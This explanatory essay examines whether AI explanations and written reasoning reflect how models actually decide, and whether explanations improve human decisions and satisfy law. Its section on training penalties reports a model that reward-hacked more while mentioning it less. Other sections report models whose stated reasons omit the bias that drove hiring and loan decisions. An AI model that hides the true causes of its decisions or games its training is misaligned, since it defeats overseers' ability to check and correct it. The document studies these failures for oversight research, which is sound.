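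Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can see inside it. This requires more than good test results, because "reliable" also covers how experts specified, built and maintained the system. Buijsman gives the example of software that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It might score well on a technical test and still fail this standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. Maya Krishnan extends the argument to discrimination, arguing that people can detect and correct it from the distribution of outcomes without examining the model's inner workings.

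The pneumonia project is the hardest case for this position. The neural networks were the most accurate models on the available data, but the test measured deaths among patients who had received treatment, and the hospital needed to know who would die without it. A defender of reliability can correctly reply that this was the wrong test, but the right one would have meant withholding intensive care from people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to get better data. Tested reliability is the stronger evidence wherever a suitable test exists, but where nobody can run one, a readable model and a doctor who knows the disease may be the only way to find the fault.

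Kate Vredenburgh argues, as Buijsman reports it, that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning that they can present their own interests, plan their lives around the rules, and hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. The argument does not depend on outcomes, so a welfare recipient whom a model selects for investigation has this right even if the model is as accurate as any official. Better test results cannot satisfy the right, and an explanation that does satisfy it does not show that the system is accurate. Unlike the pharmacist's check, self-advocacy requires a faithful explanation, because someone who receives a false reason will spend their appeal correcting a fact that made no difference to the decision.

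Buijsman agrees that people are owed explanations, but also defends explanations on the critics' own terms. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision and may ignore the system's good advice or follow its bad advice, so outcomes depend on more than the system's accuracy. Explanations also help people correct mistakes. Someone who accepts all the facts in a case can contest the reasoning behind a decision only if they know what it was, and developers who do not know why a system failed will find it harder to prevent the next failure.

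This argument supports good explanations, and Buijsman concedes that current methods mostly fall short of what it requires. In most experiments, counterfactuals and lists of important inputs have done little to improve people's decisions. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final outcomes despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based reason to reject it. The argument still gives a strong reason to doubt that a more accurate model will produce better decisions until someone has measured the decisions themselves.

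Buijsman therefore suggests using opaque systems where staff can explain the final decision without referring to them. A sepsis system can suggest which tests to run, and doctors can then make the diagnosis from results they understand. A health insurer can let software approve the claims that score well and send the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice. Every refusal then comes from a person who can give reasons for it. But the software still determines whose claims employees review. If it sends valid claims from one group to employees twice as often as valid claims from another, people in the first group will wait longer and run a greater risk of a mistaken refusal. The insurer will discover this only by comparing the groups' results.

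## Whether a language model's written reasons show how it decided

SHAP and similar programs calculate an explanation from a model's inputs and outputs. A language model can write its own explanation in the same fluent prose as its advice, so readers can easily mistake it for a first-hand account of the decision.

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a patient can take a certain drug, and the answer is no because her kidneys are too weak. Three kinds of text may come with that answer:

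- **Reasoning written before the answer**, often called a chain of thought. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the answer.
- **A rationale written after the answer.** It cannot have affected the answer, though it may still describe the cause correctly.
- **Cited sources**, such as the drug's official label.

| Text | What the doctor can check | What the check leaves open |
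|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Whether each step is right and the answer follows | Whether something outside the written steps decided the answer |
| Rationale after the answer | Whether the stated facts are true and support the answer | Whether those facts had any effect on the answer |
| Cited sources | Whether the source exists, supports the claim and applies to this patient | Whether the model used it, and what other sources say |

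The checks in the middle column help the doctor decide whether the advice is sound, but testing whether the text reflects how the model reached that advice takes an experiment on the model.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

In the standard experiment, researchers change one input detail that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the written reasons mention the detail.

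Suppose an employer uses a language model to advise recruiters on whom to interview. A tester makes two copies of each of 1,000 applications, identical except that one names the applicant Daniel and the other Danielle. The model gives advice and reasons for all 2,000 copies.

| | Danielle: interview | Danielle: reject | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Daniel: interview | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Daniel: reject | 60 | 540 | 600 |
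| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The model recommends interviews for 40% of the Daniels and 44% of the Danielles. Its advice differs in 80 pairs, with 60 favouring Danielle and 20 favouring Daniel. Some of these differences may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, but random differences should favour each name about equally often. Comparing the two counts with McNemar's test gives (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more about once in 100,000 tests.

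The tester then reads the reasons in the 80 pairs where the advice changed. Suppose six of them give the name or the applicant's sex as a reason. Twenty of the changes favoured Daniel, so chance probably produced about 20 of the 60 that favoured Danielle, and the name caused the other 40 or so. At most six of those 40 have reasons that mention the name or sex, so the name changed at least about 34 recommendations without either appearing among the reasons. Submitting some applications twice under the same name would give a better estimate of how many changes are random.

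A recruiter who saw only one copy of the application would have little chance of noticing the inconsistency. The model might write that four years' experience is too short when rejecting Daniel, but that four years is solid when recommending Danielle. Both explanations would correctly cite the experience listed in the application.

The experiment can only detect the effects of details that someone thought to change. A model that ignores names might still respond to postcodes. A name may suggest age or social class as well as sex, so the tester should try many names before attributing an effect to any one characteristic.

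In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasons included what had influenced their answers. In some prompts, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". In others, they suggested a wrong answer, which caused the largest drop in accuracy, about 36 percentage points. With both kinds of prompt, the models often wrote arguments for the wrong answer that left out what had influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

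### Hiring advice under realistic conditions

Earlier studies had found that telling language models not to discriminate removed nearly all racial and gender bias from their hiring advice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this holds when the task looks more like real recruitment. They used real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and tried four instructions against bias.

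In the simple version of the task, the four openly available models the researchers tested had gaps in interview rates of less than about two percentage points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points, and the models consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description contains phrases about diversity, but removing them left gaps of similar size.

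Asking for reasons changed the models' advice. Given Meta's details, three commercial models had racial gaps of six to nine points when they answered only yes or no, but no measurable gap when they wrote reasoning first. The gap returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although that test used an older Claude model because the newer one rejected nearly everyone. An employer who tested the models with reasoning but without the 10% limit would have found no measurable gap, then introduced one by adding a single sentence that set the limit.

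Where Karvonen and Marks found a significant gap, they searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the name did, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Some of these changes may have been random, but the gap was so large that the name must have caused many of them.

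Removing names from applications would not have solved the problem. In another test, the researchers added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Résumés that listed Howard or Morehouse, which have mostly Black students, had interview rates up to 7.6 points higher than those that listed Georgetown or Emory. College names can also suggest prestige or region, so this comparison alone does not prove that the models responded to race.

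### A correction inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activity. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers ran a separate set of invented scenarios through each model and took one average of the activations for scenarios with Black-associated names and another for those with White-associated names. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

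The correction moves every application to the midpoint of that direction:

> new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If scenarios with White-associated names average 2 along the race direction and those with Black-associated names average 6, the program sets every application's value along that direction to 4. It leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, so the model keeps most of the information about skills and experience.

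This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked on the college test, which supports the view that race, not just prestige, affected those decisions. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

An employer can apply this correction only if it has access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models that companies rent over the internet. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of its tests lacked a detailed job description. Where an employer can use the correction, it has the advantage of not relying on the written reasons, and the employer can confirm that it worked by repeating the paired test.

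### An automated search for unmentioned causes

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other details that might affect the decision. One language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details to test. For each detail, a model writes pairs of applications that differ only in that detail, and the researchers apply McNemar's test, with a stricter significance threshold because they test many details. Another model then reads the reasons given in the pairs where the decision changed. The researchers call an effect unmentioned if the reasons cite the detail in no more than 30% of those pairs.

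They tested seven models, mostly released in 2025, on three tasks.

| | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applications | 1,336 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Models with an unmentioned effect of gender | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Models with an unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Size of these effects, in percentage points | 2.7–5.1 | 1.5–6.0 | 2.6–6.0 |

All of these effects favoured women or minority groups. They were smaller than the largest gaps Karvonen and Marks found, partly because the models here wrote out their reasoning. The search also found effects that nobody had specified in advance. Three models approved more loans when the application suggested good English, and two preferred formal writing.

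A model's written reasons can change to fit its decision, as one example shows. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it wrote that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern when rejecting one, and that creditworthiness outweighed this concern when approving the other. Across the pairs where the decision changed, religion appeared as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

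In 40 tests of the method, the researchers instructed one model to favour certain applicants and hide the preference. The search caught 34 of these hidden preferences. In another 40 tests, they instructed the model to state the preference openly, and the search correctly treated every one as mentioned. On ordinary cases, the language model that read the reasons agreed with human readers 84% of the time. When it was wrong, it had usually found a mention that the humans did not see, so it is more likely to miss an unmentioned effect than to falsely report one.

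The individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern. About a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and changing one detail may have changed others by accident. Some of the details could also be legitimate grounds for a decision. A lender might reasonably care whether an applicant can understand the contract, though it should then say so in its written reasons.

Models differ widely in what their written reasoning mentions. GPT-4.1's reasoning mentioned one race-related detail in 6% of ordinary responses, while that of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok's reasoning often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity and, in the loan task, called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention, even when the detail does affect the decision. An employer using Grok would get more warning of a possible bias, but would still need the paired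 test to find out whether the denials were true.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily make its written reasons more faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with a related model that had only ordinary training. On the loan task, both models had the same number of effects on their decisions that their written reasons did not mention, though the effects differed.

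### When training penalizes what the reasons mention

A developer who dislikes what a model writes in its reasoning could train it to write something else. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google did this by accident when it applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to score well in training without doing the task properly.

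Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

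These changes could easily mislead someone who relied on the reasoning. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, rising in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. Its reasoning would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would conclude that the number had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

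In a comparable run where the penalty process no longer had access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the decline. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a hiring model, but the same thing could happen there. If the vendor of the invented hiring tool marked down any reasoning that mentioned an applicant's sex during training, the six pairs that mentioned it might fall to zero while all 80 recommendations still changed with the name. The vendor could then truthfully report that sex never appears among the tool's reasons. A buyer should ask whether the vendor trained the model on how its reasons looked and, if so, give those reasons less weight.

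### Translating internal activity into text

If the written reasons leave something out, researchers may still be able to find it in the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic developed for this purpose. It uses two copies of the language model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

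The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a false but plausible detail could survive if it did little harm to the rebuilt list. The researchers still found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested, and they checked their main examples with other methods. The descriptions could reveal what a model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation.

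For the hiring tool, a description that included "female applicant" would be a useful lead because it would show that the model contained information about the applicant's sex. It would not show that this information changed the advice. To find out whether it did, the employer would need to change the applicant's name or remove the information from the model's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did.

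Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that its researchers do not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That caution applies at least as much to an employer who wants to tell a rejected applicant the true reason for the decision.

### When written reasons are informative

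The hiring studies test written reasoning on a task where it is probably least reliable as a guide to how the model decided. A language model can judge a résumé without working through any steps, and there is a plausible argument for almost any decision about a candidate. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be a better guide on harder tasks, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer.

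Suppose a benefits office asks a model to calculate a family's entitlement from 14 payslips, three changes of address and a rule that changed in June. If the model cannot get the right total without writing down the monthly figures, those figures are part of how it reached the answer. A tester can confirm this by changing one figure in the working and letting the model continue. If the tester raises April's income by £200 and the final entitlement changes by the correct amount, the model used that figure. If the entitlement stays the same, at least part of the working did not affect the answer.

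Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can be incomplete, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out. The family's records might include £300 from an uncle, which the model could treat as a gift or as income. The working would show which it chose and use the figure correctly in the rest of the calculation. But if the model tended to treat such money as income for families with foreign names, that tendency might not appear in the working. The office could trust the arithmetic but would still need paired tests of the judgments that feed into it.

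Models also need written steps for fewer and fewer tasks. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A test result showing that a model needed to write out its reasoning may therefore not hold for the version that replaces it.

Even in hiring, the reasons are often informative. Arcuschin and colleagues found many details that significantly affected decisions and that the models discussed, such as how far a candidate lived from the job and whether they had worked abroad. An employer that did not want distance to count could have learned from the reasons that it did. Stated reasons are therefore a good place to start looking for faults, but a factor's absence from them is poor evidence that it had no effect.

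A reader can check cited sources whether or not they caused the answer. The doctor who asked about the drug can open the label, find the minimum kidney function and compare it with the patient's latest result. If the label says 30 and the patient's result is 25, the label supports the advice against the drug, even if the model produced its answer first and found the citation afterwards. The doctor should also check that the label is current and that no newer warning or exception applies, because a model can cite a real source accurately and leave out another that contradicts it.

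Such a check works less well when the answer is a judgment. The hiring tool could cite the exact line of the application that lists four years' experience both when it rejects Daniel and when it recommends Danielle. Both citations would be accurate, and a reader would have to compare the two decisions to see the effect of the name.

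## Whether people decide better when they see an explanation

The hospital's assurance case still has an undeveloped goal, which is to show that nurses make better decisions about calling a doctor when they have the alert. The vendor might offer the line about breathing rate as support, claiming that nurses who see it are more likely to accept the alert's advice when the advice is right, and to reject it when it is wrong, than nurses who see the advice alone. Testing that claim requires an experiment with nurses.

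### What the experiment has to measure

The hospital could choose 200 past cases, including 40 in which the alert was wrong, and ask nurses to decide in each whether to call a doctor. It would randomly assign the nurses to work alone, with the alert's advice, or with the advice and its explanation. The alert's own record on the same cases provides a fourth comparison. Suppose these are the average results:

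| | Correct decisions, of 200 | Right advice rejected, of 160 | Wrong advice accepted, of 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurse alone | 150 (75%) | | |
| Alert alone | 160 (80%) | | |
| Nurse with advice | 164 (82%) | 16 (10%) | 20 (50%) |
| Nurse with advice and explanation | 164 (82%) | 8 (5%) | 28 (70%) |

The explanation does not change the nurses' overall accuracy, but it makes them more willing to agree with the alert, whether or not the alert is right. They reject correct advice half as often, but they follow incorrect advice 70% of the time, up from 50%.

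The two effects cancel out only because the alert is right in 80% of these cases. If it were right in 95% and the nurses behaved the same way, their accuracy would be 88% without the explanation and 92% with it. If it were right in 60%, the figures would be 74% and 69%. A vendor could therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing which cases to test. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment that included only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the advice would do well in it.

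Studies should also compare people who use the system with the system alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which AI with explanations improved people's performance. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people using it. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, which was right 87% of the time alone. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even a bad explanation.

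### Trust, preference and guessing the output

Developers often run easier tests, asking people whether they trust the system or like its explanations, or checking whether they can predict its output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared these tests with actual decisions. They showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

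In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In another, 102 people gave their own answers, most of them with the AI's help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people giving their own answers | 37% | 63% |
| Own answers correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
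| Own answers correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

There was no difference in performance between the explanations on the prediction test. The people giving their own answers preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, so a developer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the lists, even though these people caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

People in the experiment also made more correct decisions when they saw explanations. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and either kind of explanation. Only 19 people received advice without explanations, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even so, the people who saw explanations did about as well as the AI would have done alone.

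Watching people use a system can mislead as well. When 11 people explained their decisions aloud as they made them, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants examine the explanations more closely. If a hospital asks nurses to talk through a few flags, the nurses may check them more carefully than they would on a night shift.

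### When people and the system are about equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that people and the AI would have about the same accuracy and each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a US law school admission test, with about 100 people in each group after screening. Some people worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted influential words, and for the law school questions it was a short argument written by a person.

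On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer resulted in 88%, and no type of explanation significantly improved on showing the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. Showing the AI's confidence made that baseline harder to beat, so explanations might still help people who would otherwise see only the answer.

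Explaining the AI's answer had no overall effect on accuracy, but on the beer reviews and law school questions it improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes on their own, which may have taught them to be wary. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw explanations chosen by a person called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

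Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could average results from different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference.

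That finding averages very different experiments, so some explanations could have helped while others did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI. They did find a clear effect of people's skill relative to the AI's. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

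Two tasks from a single study illustrate the difference. An AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the hospital might gain more from choosing which nurses answer the alert than from changing what the alert shows.

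Most of these experiments used members of the public or students, but some evidence comes from doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for part of either gain.

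Wrong advice can mislead clinicians too. *An Exploratory Study*, an article on how well language models interpret urological images, cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when an AI system was deliberately biased against groups including elderly and obese patients. The hospital's experiment should therefore include errors that follow a pattern as well as the scattered errors of a good model, and show clinicians each kind with and without the explanation.

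### When an explanation makes checking easier

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it.

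In one experiment, people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", were tedious to follow and did not reduce overreliance at any maze size.

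In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The highlighted route again helped on large mazes, which makes the original finding more convincing.

In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version. Even if 18% of all people would accept a wrong answer at least once, there would be about a 5% chance that a group of 15 included none of them. A system that can detect that its route crosses a wall could also withdraw the suggestion instead of relying on a person to reject it.

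These results apply best to explanations that let a person confirm the answer, such as the drug-dose warning discussed earlier. An explanation such as "breathing rate" does not make it easier for a nurse to find out whether a patient will deteriorate.

Checking a factual claim falls somewhere in between, because a person can compare the AI's verdict with documents. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, people could use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third only the verdict and a confidence figure. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used.

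| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right verdicts that people used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts that people used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| People who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences between groups in the first two rows were not significant. People said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI's output with or without an explanation.

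People in the experiment still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they could open the evidence with one click. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment does not establish what effect the documents had. People who saw explanations opened fewer documents without using significantly more wrong verdicts, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. But only four of the claims had wrong verdicts, and with other claims, opening fewer documents might have led to more mistakes.

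### Explanations generated at random

People may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Researchers can test for this by giving one group a fake explanation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews with such a group. Highlighting the words LIME identified as important raised people's accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. Any highlighting may have made people more willing to follow a system that was better at the task than they were.

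*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes the same control with doctors. In a test on 10 cases, researchers shuffled the factors in an explanation and the contributions assigned to them, without telling the doctors that the explanations were false.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with no special expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates based on the COMPAS data. The researchers had altered the data so that ethnicity and sex did not help predict reoffending. Each person made some decisions alone, some with AI advice that was right half the time, and some with the same kind of advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers had no access to the COMPAS model, so they produced the charts with a random number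 generator. The study therefore tests the effect of warning people about bias, and cannot show what an accurate explanation of bias would do.

Daish and colleagues report that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone. One of their measures was the gap between a person's accuracy for Black and White candidates, or for men and women. The last row of the table, added here, shows the average gap that chance would produce for someone who treated both groups identically and was right 60% of the time.

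| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Gap by ethnicity, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Luck matters so much because the researchers counted a gap in either direction as unfair. A person who decides on four Black and four White candidates can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a 25-point gap without any bias. With more decisions, these chance gaps tend to shrink. The reported gaps are no larger than luck would produce, so they could have shrunk without any change in how people treated the groups. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but that is hard to reconcile with this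 arithmetic.

The share of parole refusals that were correct also rose, from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the charts. This is the study's best evidence of better decisions, but it also rests on very few refusals per person in the first condition. Overall accuracy did not change, and agreement with the AI was about the same without the charts (59%) as with them (57%). People also found the system significantly harder to use with the charts. A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and compare random charts with accurate ones.

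### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* that people tend to fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it, and that an explanation defending it gives them little help in considering alternatives. Miller proposes that, instead of recommending an option, software should give evidence for and against each one the person is considering. A doctor who suspected an infection would see which results fit that diagnosis and which count against it, and could then do the same for a blood clot. The proposal is based on research suggesting that experts first think of a few likely answers and then look for evidence to distinguish between them.

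Miller intends this approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. It might suit a doctor at the bedside better than a nurse who has to answer one flag after another.

The proposal comes in a position paper, and the evidence for it is indirect. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and others on ways to make people think before they accept advice, such as having them make their own decision first. These methods slightly reduced overreliance, but they did not significantly improve overall performance, and people liked them least. Miller also reports that all but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred an adviser who comments on their ideas to one who gives an answer. That vote is weak support, because preference predicted performance badly in the food experiment.

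Bansal and colleagues tested something close to Miller's proposal by highlighting evidence for both possible answers. People did not do significantly better than with the confidence figure alone. This result does not refute the proposal, because people still saw the AI's recommendation, which Miller would remove.

Removing the recommendation could also make decisions less accurate. In the food experiment, advice without explanation raised accuracy from 46% to 68%. When a system is much more accurate than its users, evidence alone would have to be very persuasive to match that gain. Software would still select the evidence, and a one-sided selection could steer people as effectively as a recommendation.

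### Deciding in advance what an explanation is for

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may have been poor, or the decisions may have had no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell which. Before developers test an explanation, they should specify the decision it is meant to help with, the possible outcomes, and how good or bad each combination of decision and outcome would be. They can then calculate how much a perfect reasoner would gain from the information about each case.

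For example, suppose the earlier toy alert, which uses only age and lactate, monitors 100 patients. Half are older, and a fifth of each age group has high lactate. Twenty will deteriorate, according to the alert's figures. Suppose also that scoring deducts three points for each missed patient and one for each false alarm.

- **Ignoring the differences between patients**, the best policy is never to call a doctor. It misses 20 patients and costs 60 points, while calling for everyone would cost 80.
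- **Using age and lactate perfectly**, the nurse calls a doctor for the 20 patients with high lactate. Eight of them deteriorate and 12 are false alarms. She misses the other 12 patients who deteriorate, so the total cost is 12 + (12 × 3) = 48 points.

The difference of 12 points is the most that an explanation could save by helping her tell these patients apart. Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation. The hospital actually considers one miss as bad as 10 false alarms, which makes it worth calling a doctor for anyone with a risk above 9%. That includes every patient in the toy example, so the theoretic value is zero. An explanation could then help only a nurse who didn't know to call every time, and telling her directly would be simpler.

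The next step is to find out how much of the useful information people's unaided decisions already reflect. If the best use of the nurses' own judgments would bring the cost down to 50 points, an explanation could lower it by at most two more. An experiment then measures how much people actually gain from seeing the explanation. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking that the first two values are high before running that experiment.

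Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfect reasoner who already has the case data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Anyone who offers such an explanation therefore assumes that people don't use all the information in front of them. Fok and Weld hold that explanations help only so far as they let people verify an answer, but Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can also help indirectly, by drawing attention to something in the case that the person had overlooked.

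The main evidence from Guo and colleagues is a reanalysis of finished experiments. In the review tasks from Bansal and colleagues, the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing results. That is plausible, but they already knew the results when they did the analysis. A stronger test would be to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run. A further demonstration, on auditing models for toxic training data, used a language model in place of human participants, so it provides no evidence about people.

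The calculation also depends on how bad someone judges each outcome to be and on which decision they study. An explanation might not improve the nurse's decision but still help a patient's family challenge it afterwards. To count that benefit, the hospital would have to treat the family's choice about whether to challenge as a separate decision, and judge its outcomes separately.

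## When laws accept an explanation and when they require performance evidence

Hospitals and lenders can ask a supplier for any evidence they like, but the law sets a minimum. Some rules require evidence that a system performs well, while others require only an explanation, which may go to a clinician or to the person the decision affects. The table compares seven rules as they stood in early December 2026.

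| Rule | Who must show what, and to whom | What compliance establishes | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusion for clinical software | The developer shows clinicians the basis for the advice | Clinicians have the means to check the advice | Yes |
| US review of medical devices | The developer shows the regulator evidence of safety and performance | Performance was adequate in the evidence submitted | Yes |
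| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The company behind an automated decision tells the person how it used their data | The person has a chance to object | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer gives the user's staff the means to oversee the system | Staff have a chance to catch errors | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The developer achieves "appropriate" accuracy and declares it to users | Accuracy reached a level the developer can defend | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
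| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organization using the system explains its role to the person affected | The person has a chance to object | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
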